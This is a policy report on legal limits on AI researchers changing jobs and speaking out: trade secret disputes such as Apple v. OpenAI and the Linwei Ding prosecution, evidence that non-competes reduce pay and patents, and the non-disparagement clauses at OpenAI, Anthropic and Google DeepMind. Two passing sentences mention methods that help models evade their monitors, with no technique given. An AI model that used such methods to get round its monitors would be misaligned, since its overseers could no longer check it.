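An AI company could try the same argument if a startup hired its staff and then matched its best model implausibly soon. But AI companies release stronger models all the time, and a sudden improvement might come from extra chips, published research or good luck. A recipe that a former employee remembered would be even harder to trace, since there might be no copied file to start from.

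### Apple's dispute with OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI is about hardware, not dangerous AI, but it shows how trade secret law applies when a large group of people change employers. Apple filed it on July 10, 2026, against OpenAI, its hardware business io Products and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) summarises the court filings. Apple alleges that former employees took its secrets and used them to help OpenAI develop hardware, and that Tan and Liu broke their employment agreements. OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit.

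Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. Under California law, that alone doesn't show misuse of trade secrets, even though many of them presumably remember a good deal about Apple's products.

OpenAI has also argued that Apple didn't protect its secrets well enough, which concerns the "reasonable measures" element. A lawyer interviewed for AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026) doubted that this defence would succeed. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reported that in October OpenAI accused Apple in turn. OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims. Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026) says there were 1,000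 files and that Apple replied there was no evidence for the claim.

On October 16 the court in Apple's case approved an agreement in which the defendants promised not to use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and to give Apple's expert forensic copies of any devices and accounts that held it. No court has ruled on whether anyone took a trade secret. The inspection may show what is on Liu's devices, but Tan spent 24 years at Apple, and no inspection can separate his memory of its secrets from his skill as a designer.

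### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that ordinary trade secret theft requires the thief to know that the act will injure the owner and benefit someone else, while economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign power.

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, was charged with both. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup, and he later founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before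 he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding of espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions, but his ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the US government sanctioned his company and four related investment entities in October, while Ding was appealing.

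Prosecutors could date Ding's uploads and count the pages. If he had resigned without taking any files and built similar systems in China from memory, they would have had much more trouble proving which secrets he used. Trade secret law might not have stopped him from using his general skill there, although export controls restrict some transfers of technology regardless of who owns it.

### Confidentiality agreements that act like non-competes

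A confidentiality agreement can cover more than trade secrets, because the company writes the definition of "confidential information". The order against Li relied on the definition in his agreement with xAI.

In *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024), law professors Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman studied confidentiality agreements disclosed in federal trade secret lawsuits. They argue that many cover far more than trade secrets and can work like non-competes. A clause that covers nearly everything someone learned at work, with no end date, makes it risky to do similar work for anyone else. Yet courts have usually treated confidentiality agreements as harmless and enforced them with less scrutiny than non-competes. Hrdy and Seaman want courts to judge a clause by how it affects an employee's ability to work, whatever its title.

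In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce a confidentiality clause against a former employee of a firm that used statistical methods to trade securities. The clause defined confidential information so broadly that it covered anything usable in, or relating to, that kind of trading. The court held that this effectively barred Brown from his profession for life.

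An AI company could write a contract clause claiming all "methods for training or evaluating large models" that an employee learns on the job. The clause would cover published techniques, and a cautious researcher might turn down a job at another company because she couldn't tell what she was allowed to use. California courts would probably strike it down. In states friendlier to employers, she might have to defend a lawsuit to find out whether the clause is enforceable.

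Employers can fairly reply that a confidentiality agreement should cover more than trade secrets. A company may want to protect customer data, personnel files or an unannounced release date without having to prove that each has economic value. A definition of confidential information that excludes public information and general skill would still protect all of these.

A broad clause could stop a departing employee from taking dangerous expertise elsewhere when trade secret law would not. But it would also stop her from using what she knows about testing models, and make her more nervous about warning anyone.

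### How trade secret law does on the four tests

Unlike a non-compete, trade secret law governs what a researcher does at a new employer. The duty lasts as long as the information stays secret, and it can bind the new employer as well as the researcher. But it restricts which information they use, not how safely they work. A startup does not commit misappropriation if it trains a dangerous model with its own methods and never tests it.

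Trade secret law is poorly suited to stopping dangerous knowledge from moving, because liability depends on who owns a method, not on what the method does. Judges can consider the public interest when they decide whether to issue an order, but a method's danger isn't an element of the claim. A researcher who took a secret safety test to a careless startup to help it check its models properly might be liable, while a company that sold the same startup its own method for evading monitors would be using its own property.

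Enforcing a trade secret is mostly up to its owner. The US Attorney General can also prosecute theft and ask a civil court to stop violations, but in doing so enforces the owner's rights. If the owner agrees to the transfer, there is normally no theft to prosecute, however dangerous the information.

A company could use its ownership of trade secrets to impose safety terms. It might let the researcher use a secret recipe at the startup if the startup agreed to run certain tests and publish the results. The startup would then have a safety obligation that the old company could sue to enforce. But a startup that didn't need the recipe would have no reason to agree, and the old company could drop the condition later in exchange for money.

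The immunity for confidential reports to the government helps employees who want to warn of a danger, but secrecy still makes it hard for them to tell the public or another laboratory. Companies also use trade secrecy to resist disclosure laws. xAI challenged a California statute that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't shown its own data or methods to be uniquely sensitive. A legislature can therefore require some disclosures that a company would refuse to make, but a departing employee can't give herself the right to make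 them.

Trade secret law can also stop safety methods from spreading. The trade secrets that xAI listed in its case against OpenAI included "proprietary safety tuning protocols". If those protocols qualify as secrets, xAI is free to publish them, but an engineer who left to make a rival's chatbot safer would need xAI's permission to use them.

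## What do limits on changing jobs cost workers and innovation?

When an American state makes non-competes easier to enforce, people change jobs less, earn less and file fewer patents. By the best recent estimates, a typical change of this kind reduces patents by 13% to 18%. Employers benefit because they can train staff and share secrets with less fear of losing both to a rival. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary workers and inventors before ChatGPT, so it is only a rough guide to how much restrictions harm AI researchers.

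### How many people sign non-competes

*Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) estimates from a 2014 survey of 11,505 workers that 18.1% of American workers, or about 28 million people, had a non-compete. The share was 35% in computing and mathematical jobs. Other estimates listed in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2023) range from 11% to 47%. The range is wide partly because many people don't know what they signed. Almost 30% of those surveyed in 2014 couldn't or wouldn't say whether they had a non-compete, often because they had never heard of one.

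Starr and colleagues found that only 10% of workers with a noncompete tried to negotiate over it, and that more than 30% first learned of it after they had accepted the job. About a quarter of those who learned late said they would have reconsidered the offer if they had known.

Non-competes were also nearly as common in states that don't enforce them as in states that do, so some workers may have turned down jobs because of clauses their state's courts wouldn't have enforced.

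### Gilson's explanation of Silicon Valley

The best-known argument that non-competes hold back innovation comes from the law professor Ronald Gilson. In 1999 he argued that Silicon Valley pulled ahead of a rival technology centre, the Route 128 corridor near Boston, because California doesn't enforce non-competes and Massachusetts does. In his account, Californian engineers could take what they knew to a competitor or start their own company, which spread ideas quickly and produced more startups. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) reports that Gilson regarded California's nineteenth-century ban as a "historical accident" of hurried lawmaking.

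A theory is hard to test by comparing two regions that differ in so many other ways. In 2006 the economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that computer workers in California changed employers within their region more often than those elsewhere. But they warned that they had no direct evidence that the law was the reason, and couldn't rule out other causes such as local culture. The law isn't enough by itself to create a technology hub like Silicon Valley. In the mid-1980s Alaska, North Dakota and West Virginia didn't enforce non-competes either, and none of them developed one.

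Michigan provided a better test. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but an antitrust reform in 1985 repealed the ban, apparently by mistake. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis don't mention non-competes as a motive, and two Michigan employment lawyers told Marx and colleagues that the change had surprised everyone. So the legislature probably wasn't responding to something already happening in the job market.

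The researchers used patent records to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states without enforceable non-competes before the change. They counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. Outside the car industry, Michigan's inventors became 19.8% less likely to change employers compared with inventors in the other states. The raw rate of moves in Michigan didn't drop, but it levelled off while the rate elsewhere kept rising.

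The effect was stronger for specialists. An inventor whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in one field than average was a further 12.4% less likely to move. Marx and colleagues contrast a C++ programmer, who can work in almost any industry, with a speech recognition scientist, whose best offers come from her employer's direct competitors. A researcher who trains very large language models is much more like the speech scientist.

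The evidence from Michigan supports the first half of Gilson's argument, that non-competes keep inventors from changing jobs. It took studies of many more states to establish whether innovation suffers as a result.

### What happens to pay

In *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Lipsitz and Starr (2022) found that Oregon's 2008 ban on non-competes for hourly workers raised those workers' wages by 2% to 3% on average. The gain grew to 6% after five years, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business. If all the average gain went to the minority who had signed a non-compete, they would have earned 14% to 21% more. Lipsitz and Starr think the true figure is lower, because the ban probably also helped workers who hadn't signed one.

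Hawaii's ban covered technology workers, who have more in common with AI staff. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that it also raised earnings, according to Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz's review of earlier work.

Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz tracked changes in every state's non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. About 90% of the changes came from court rulings, which are less likely than new statutes to reflect local economic conditions. They ranked states by how easily an employer could enforce a non-compete and found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile, where enforcement is easier, cuts the average worker's earnings by about 2%. Earnings also fell for workers just across the state border. They estimate that ending enforcement nationwide would raise average pay by 3.5% to 13.7%, though that would be a much larger change than any in their data.

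The results are less clear for highly paid workers. One study of executives found that stricter enforcement lowers pay, while another found that it raises pay. A third study found that physicians earn more in states with stricter enforcement. An executive can hire a lawyer and ask for more money in exchange for signing, and a famous AI researcher presumably can too.

### What happens to patents and startups

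Two studies found that innovation falls when noncompete agreements become easier to enforce. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, estimate that an average increase in enforceability cuts a state's patents by 16% to 18%, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cite often. The effect grows over time and lasts at least ten years. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, looked at 26 legal changes between 1991 and 2016 and found a fall of 13%. In a later summary for ProMarket, they put it at about 14% within five years.

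A fall in patents could mean that companies were keeping more inventions secret rather than inventing less, so both teams checked for this. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that patents also fell for drugs and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because rivals can easily copy a product once it is on sale. Reinmuth and Rockall reasoned that a shift towards secrecy would reduce patents on manufacturing processes more than patents on products, since processes are easier to hide, but they found no such pattern.

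The most likely explanation is that ideas spread less when fewer people change jobs. According to the ProMarket summary, the share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31% after a typical tightening, and by 64% at companies backed by venture capital. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that the effect was twice as large for patents that build on another American company's work as for those that don't. Reinmuth and Rockall report that patents fell by 32% in newer technologies, such as many kinds of software, and by about 13% in older ones.

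The teams disagree about startups. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that stricter enforcement of non-competes leads to fewer new businesses, while Reinmuth and Rockall found little effect on business formation and think existing companies account for most of the lost innovation. The evidence partly confirms Gilson's account. It is fairly strong that job moves spread ideas, but mixed on whether non-competes prevent startups.

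### What employers get in return

The case for non-competes is that a company won't invest in employees who can take what they learn elsewhere. If it spends a year teaching an engineer to run very large training jobs, a competitor can hire her the next day and benefit from her skills without paying to teach her. A non-compete makes the investment safer and may make the company more willing to share its secrets with her.

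Some evidence suggests that companies invest more when noncompete agreements are enforced more strictly. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that stricter enforcement led listed companies to invest more in intangible assets, which include research, but these companies ended up with fewer patents. The extra spending didn't make up for the ideas they no longer got from outside. Jeffers also found that companies invested more, but in physical assets, with no increase in intangible ones.

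The survey by Starr and colleagues also provides some evidence for the employers' side. Workers who learned about their non-compete before accepting the job earned 9.7% more than similar workers without one. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to have had training in the past year and 4.3 points more likely to say that their employer shared all job-related information with them. Workers who found out after accepting had no such advantage in pay or training, and were 13.4 points less likely to say that their employer shared information.

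The non-compete may not have caused these differences. Employers who are open about their contracts may treat people better in general, and Starr and colleagues call their results descriptive. Their test suggests that unmeasured differences between workers could explain the whole pay gap for the early group if they mattered about a quarter as much as the measured ones.

California's AI companies are evidence against the strongest version of the employers' argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent enormous sums on research even though they can't enforce non-competes there. The possible profits are evidently large enough to justify the risk that staff will leave. Employers may have a better argument about information sharing, since a company that can't delay departures has more reason to limit who sees its results.

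### How AI knowledge spreads through hiring

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied AI workers separately. They used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to test whether companies become more productive when they hire AI workers from places that employ a lot of them. They gave each of 3,502 listed American companies an "AI pool" score for each year:

$$\text{AI pool} = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{\text{AI workers}_i}{\text{all workers}_i}$$

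Here *p_i* is the share of the company's AI hires over the past five years who came from employer *i*. Suppose a bank gets half its AI hires from a firm where 10% of staff work on AI, and half from one where 2% do. The bank's score is 6%.

Wang and colleagues then compared these scores with sales, adjusting for each company's capital, materials and staff. Doubling the score was associated with about 0.35% more sales, or about 0.14% when they also accounted for the hiring of other IT workers. That difference is small, but AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce. Wang and colleagues calculate that, relative to their numbers, the benefit of hiring them was two to three times that of hiring other IT staff.

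About 86% of the yearly scores were zero, so the result may reflect whether a company hired any AI workers more than where it hired them from.

Successful companies may find it easier to hire from the best employers, in which case the hires wouldn't explain the success. To account for this, Wang and colleagues measured how strictly non-competes are enforced in the states each company's AI hires came from. They assumed that enforcement influences whom a company can hire but doesn't otherwise affect its sales. With this method, the link between hiring and sales remained and was slightly larger.

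This doesn't show what would happen if a state banned non-competes. In one of the study's own checks, companies that had hired AI workers had higher sales when the hires came from states with stricter laws. We would expect the opposite if strict laws mainly cut companies off from useful knowledge. The measure may reflect other differences between states.

The study also provides little evidence about the few thousand people who build the most advanced models. It identified about 1.2 million AI workers by terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" or "random forests" in job titles and descriptions. The 20,900 research and engineering staff whom Zeki Data tracked at ten companies would be less than 2% of that group, even if they all worked in the United States. The sample includes only hiring companies that are publicly listed, so it leaves out OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, which was still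 private when the data end. Sales are also a poor measure of a frontier researcher's contribution. If she brings a better training method to a startup with nothing to sell, the startup's model may improve a great deal without any increase in sales.

The study adds to the evidence that people take AI knowledge with them when they change jobs, but its estimate could be far too low or far too high for any particular researcher.

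### What AI researchers lose

Garden leave protects a researcher's salary but keeps her away from the work. She can read published papers, but she can't run experiments that need thousands of chips or see what her colleagues have discovered since she left. If she works for three years at each job and then has to wait a year before starting the next, she will spend a quarter of her career on leave.

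Some people avoid the wait by leaving their field. Mueller (2022) found that inventors were 25% more likely to move to another industry after their state made non-competes easier to enforce, and that their new jobs suited them less well. In an earlier version of the paper, Mueller estimated that inventors whom non-competes had pushed into a new industry became 30% less productive, while those who changed industry freely became 16% more productive. An AI researcher pushed out of her field might spend a year building fraud-detection software for a bank and then find that no frontier AI company wants to hire her.

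A researcher who can't leave quickly also has less bargaining power. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz found that where non-competes are strictly enforced, people's pay depends on the job market when they started. Where non-competes are hard to enforce, pay reflects the best job market since they were hired, because they could use other offers to get a raise or a better job. In AI the difference in pay could be very large. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Someone who joined a London laboratory in 2020 and can't start at a rival for a year will find it harder to use such an offer than a colleague in California.

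Bargaining power affects safety decisions as well as pay. A manager who knows that a researcher could leave for a competitor next week has good reason to take her seriously when she asks for another safety test.

Immigration rules can make these limits harder on foreign workers. An engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. A 12-month non-compete lasts about six times as long. She could look for a job the clause doesn't cover, but the new employer would have to sponsor her. She also has more to lose than a citizen does from a clause that may be unenforceable, because she may have to leave the country before a court can decide. Garden leave is easier on her, because she is still employed and her visa probably remains valid until the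 leave ends.

The public also loses if restrictions keep people out of safety work. A government testing institute or a nonprofit research group isn't usually a competitor, so a carefully drafted non-compete wouldn't stop a researcher from joining one. The non-compete might even make such a job more attractive, because she could start immediately. Garden leave normally rules out these jobs until it ends, so a government may have to wait months for an expert it needs. Both non-competes and garden leave can also keep her from moving to a more careful AI company. None of these studies counts moves into safety work, so the size of this loss is unknown.

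### The same number can support opposite policies

These studies treat the spread of knowledge as a benefit. On that view, if stricter enforcement cuts patents by 16%, it is harmful, and a government that wants growth should restrict non-competes, as Britain has promised to do. But people who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe may want the most powerful methods to spread more slowly, and they could cite the same 16% drop as a reason to keep DeepMind's non-competes.

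Both sides can accept the estimate. They disagree about whether the lost innovation would have done more good than harm, which patent counts don't measure. The economists assume it would have. That is reasonable for most technologies, but much less so for a method that helps models evade their monitors.

The 16% fall in patents may not be a gain even for someone who wants slower progress, because restrictions also slow safety research. Suppose that a dangerous model is 36 months away at today's pace, and that stricter non-competes slow research by the percentages in this table. The percentages come from the 16% and 32% falls in patents, but patents are only a loose guide to the pace of AI research, so the example is only illustrative.

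| Research on making models more capable | Safety research | Months until the dangerous model | Safety research done by then, in months at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 36 | 36 |
| 16% slower | 16% slower | 43 | 36 |
| 16% slower | 32% slower | 43 | 29 |
| 32% slower | 16% slower | 53 | 44 |

If restrictions slow safety research and other AI research equally, the dangerous model arrives seven months later, but safety researchers have done no more work by then. The delay helps them only if restrictions slow safety research less than other AI research. It could still help a government that needs more time to pass a law.

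Non-competes could slow the spread of capabilities research more than safety research. Safety researchers publish many of their findings, so their ideas can spread without anyone changing jobs, while companies increasingly keep the methods behind their strongest models secret. But safety research is a small field that depends heavily on a few people, and a non-compete that delays even one of them could set it back.

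The effects of these restrictions also depend on which companies they slow down. A non-compete at a leading laboratory mostly holds back the competitors that would have hired its staff. If those competitors are careless, fewer of them may reach dangerous capabilities, and the leader may feel less pressure to rush. If they are more careful than the leader, the same clause helps the less careful company stay ahead. It would also leave knowledge of the most powerful systems in fewer hands, which is a separate danger if the leader misuses those systems.

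## What did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make staff sign about criticism?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in its standard severance agreements but did not tie them to equity. Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain still have contracts that forbid them from ever criticising Google. All three companies have since made concessions, and OpenAI says it never took anyone's vested equity, but the clauses probably still kept people quiet.

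### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed OpenAI's terms in May 2024. She wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from soon afterwards, dates the practice to at least 2017. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI that year, when it was still purely a nonprofit, had no equity to lose. The company added the threat of losing equity for later staff.

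A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *call for attorneys for openai employees and ex employees*, pieces together from press reports how the arrangement worked:

1. OpenAI paid employees partly in profit participation units, a form of equity that vested over time.
2. A line in the employment contract required anyone who left to sign a "general release" or give up the units, including vested ones.
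3. When someone left, OpenAI presented the release. The term normally means giving up legal claims against an employer, but OpenAI's version also contained the lifetime ban on criticism.
4. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all her vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

An employee who read her contract carefully when she joined would have known she would have to sign something when she left, but would have had no reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism.

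The ban covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A derogatory statement, unlike a defamatory one, can be true. Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit in the published extract.

Some people had only a week to decide whether to sign, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, which summarises hundreds of documents leaked to Vox. That left little time to find a lawyer and work out whether a threat to millions of dollars was real, and most employees signed.

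OpenAI could also apply pressure less openly, by blocking employees from selling their equity. Because the company was private, they could sell their units only when it allowed a sale, as in the Thrive deal of 2023. A former employee who had gone on to work at METR commented on the LessWrong post that these chances came only occasionally, and that OpenAI had refused requests to donate the equity or give it to a colleague. Someone excluded from every sale would still own the units but might never get anything for them.

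Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign the agreement, so its secrecy term didn't stop him from talking about it. Refusals like his mattered because people who signed couldn't warn the next person to leave, and many current employees didn't know the terms existed.

### What Altman said, and what OpenAI changed

After Vox's first report, Sam Altman apologised for the threat to equity and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have". Within days, Vox published documents that made that claim harder to believe. Gizmodo reports that Altman had signed some of the papers containing the clawback provisions, as had Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, a former head of personnel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had reportedly signed the restrictive exit agreement.

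Altman's signature shows that these terms had formal approval from the top of the company. It doesn't prove that he knew how his staff were using them, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Departing employees faced the same threat whether or not Altman knew.

On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, in a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo's refusal therefore shouldn't have cost him his vested equity. OpenAI also promised to remove the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and to release former employees from the ban "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologised for the distress.

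OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the agreement was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg describes the release as covering a majority of former employees. There is a fair reason to treat mutual agreements differently, because OpenAI can't cancel its own promise without the other person's consent, but it could still have offered to release those who wanted that. The exception may matter more than its size suggests, since the people most likely to negotiate a mutual clause are senior staff with lawyers, who often know the most.

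In its release emails, OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce" any part of the agreement, but released others only from the bans on criticism and on recruiting colleagues. One person in the second group noticed that they still had to keep the criticism ban secret, so announcing the release might break the agreement. This person asked OpenAI's personnel department for permission to mention the release, and got it. The former employee at METR pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so nobody could be sure that an email was enough.

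### Anthropic's severance terms

In mid-2024, after OpenAI's terms had drawn attention to other AI companies' terms, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated publicly that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, so employees didn't risk losing that equity by criticising the company. He wrote that Anthropic had, however, included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing these terms since June 1 because it recognised that using them routinely conflicted with its mission.

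Severance is extra pay that a company offers to some departing staff, usually those it has dismissed or laid off. Someone who rejects the severance agreement loses this pay, often worth a few weeks' or months' salary, but keeps what they have already earned. At least one person who left Anthropic in 2023 said the company had never offered such an agreement.

McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". A critic replied that the agreements he knew about were clear and explicitly forbade signers to mention the non-disparagement clause. Someone who had signed one confirmed this and said that Anthropic had since granted a release. McCandlish then clarified that he wasn't denying that confidential agreements had existed, only saying that everyone could now talk about them.

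The critics seem to have been right about the wording of at least some agreements. McCandlish may not have seen those versions, but his first statement made the secrecy sound like a drafting problem. Anthropic had also waited until people asked questions, although it says it had already begun changing its contracts.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who had already signed it if they raised concerns about safety at the company. One commenter asked whether Anthropic would still enforce it on other subjects. In a follow-up, McCandlish said the company would continue to honour mutual agreements, which didn't settle the question. Anthropic later wrote a limit on non-disparagement clauses into its safety framework.

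### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The public learned of the clause at DeepMind because an engineer broke it. Sofia Liguori joined the London laboratory in 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She came to oppose Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss the contract in a team meeting, and that Google deleted articles containing the word "genocide" that she had shared in internal channels.

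In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. More than 600 employees, including Liguori, had petitioned the chief executive against the deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned on October 20 and began giving interviews, although her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but a lawsuit from Google was a different kind of risk.

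IBTimes UK reports that another DeepMind researcher resigned in October over military work, and that colleagues in Britain started checking their own contracts. Several found the same clause. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) says the Washington Post broke the story on November 3, after examining one contract and speaking to two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Nobody outside Google knows how many people the clause covers.

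Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that, in response, a Google executive told British staff that the company doesn't apply the restriction to people who have left. It also reports that a spokesperson confirmed Google had recently removed from new contracts the section that extended the ban beyond employment. New hires will therefore be free to criticise Google once they leave, but apparently not while they work there. A spokesperson quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* said, "we've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

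Existing contracts haven't changed, and the staff who complained want Google to delete the clause from those too. Their request seems reasonable. If Google never means to use the clause against former employees, deleting it would take some paperwork, while new management may not honor one executive's verbal assurance.

Liguori's case also shows a weakness in promises that cover only safety. She left over military contracts and, as Biddle notes, not over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Under a promise like the one McCandlish made in 2024, she would have had to argue that criticism of a weapons or surveillance contract is a safety concern. The company might reject that argument, even though many people would accept it.

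### How the three cases compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff signed | On leaving | With a severance offer; in some countries, on joining | On joining |
| What a critic could lose | All vested equity, plus unlimited damages | Severance pay, or damages; never vested equity | Damages in a lawsuit |
| Was the clause itself secret? | Yes | In at least some agreements | No secrecy term reported |
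| Change for new agreements | Clause removed, 2024 | Clause removed from standard terms, 2024 | No ban after leaving, 2026 |
| Change for people who had already signed | Most released; mutual agreements excepted | No enforcement against safety concerns; some people fully released | A statement that Google won't enforce it against leavers |

OpenAI's terms were by far the harshest, because the company threatened to take away pay that people had already earned and hid the threat from those who would face it next. Anthropic's terms were closer to ordinary business practice, and even their secrecy is common in severance agreements. DeepMind's clause involves less money than OpenAI's but lasts just as long, and staff accepted it before they knew of anything they might want to criticise.

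### Why a clause can silence people without a lawsuit

A departing employee doesn't need to expect a lawsuit to keep quiet. She only needs to think that the risk outweighs what she would gain by speaking. Her expected cost is roughly:

$$p\,(c + qD) + rE$$

Here *p* is the chance that the company sues, *c* is the cost of defending herself, *q* is the chance that she loses and *D* is the damages she would then owe. The company takes or freezes her equity, worth *E*, with probability *r*.

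Suppose she has $2 million in equity and sees a 3% chance of losing it. She also sees a 2% chance of a lawsuit, which would cost $300,000 to defend and carry a 10% chance of losing and owing $5 million. These numbers are invented, for a clause that would probably fail in court and that the company would probably never use. Her expected cost is still $76,000, of which $60,000 comes from the threat to her equity. A believable promise to leave the equity alone cuts the total to $16,000. If the company also promises not to sue, and that lowers the chance of a lawsuit from 2% to 0.2%, the total falls to $1,600.

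Promises not to enforce the clause therefore help considerably, even if deleting it is better. But the formula probably understates the deterrent, because few people can weigh a possible $5 million judgment by its expected value alone. The person who gives a warning also bears the whole loss, even though most of the benefit goes to the public.

It is also hard for an employee to know what a clause forbids. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter, who had not seen the contracts, argued that OpenAI's agreement was unenforceable, partly because contract law generally doesn't let one side add a surprising new term without giving something in return. The former employee at METR later got similar legal advice, and had assumed when signing that the clause couldn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* interpreted a related term much more broadly, as a ban on any action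 that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, who had worked at OpenAI, argued that this term only stopped people from taking the company's business relationships. Since even careful readers disagreed, an employee with a week to decide might reasonably have assumed the worst. Some laws void or limit clauses like these, but she would have to know which of them applied to her.

Secrecy makes this worse because an employee who can't mention the clause can't ask former colleagues how they read it or find out whether the company has ever enforced it. Outsiders can also mistake her silence for approval.

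Money may not have been the main pressure on everyone. The former employee at METR said that financial penalties had never affected any decision, and that it hadn't occurred to them that OpenAI could take back equity. Wanting a reputation for keeping agreements probably did have some effect, because AI companies have to trust outside evaluators with confidential information. If that is typical, these clauses work best on conscientious people, whose warnings would also be among the most credible.

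One DeepMind employee told the Washington Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Google may have left a standard clause in its contracts without thinking about it, but the clause would have much the same effect on a nervous employee.

Liguori took the opposite approach and broke the clause openly. In Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), she distinguishes between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries" and encourages others to speak. Google's assurance came within about two weeks of her resignation, so in her case the real limits were looser than they appeared. But this is only one case, and suing a new mother who had just been on the BBC would have been terrible publicity, so a less visible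 critic might not have had the same protection.

### Trying to find out who was still bound

*Non-Disparagement Canaries* also tried to identify which former OpenAI employees the agreement still silenced. It compiled an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being released. The post invited anyone who wasn't bound to say so, on the theory that each statement would make the others' silence stronger evidence that they were still bound.

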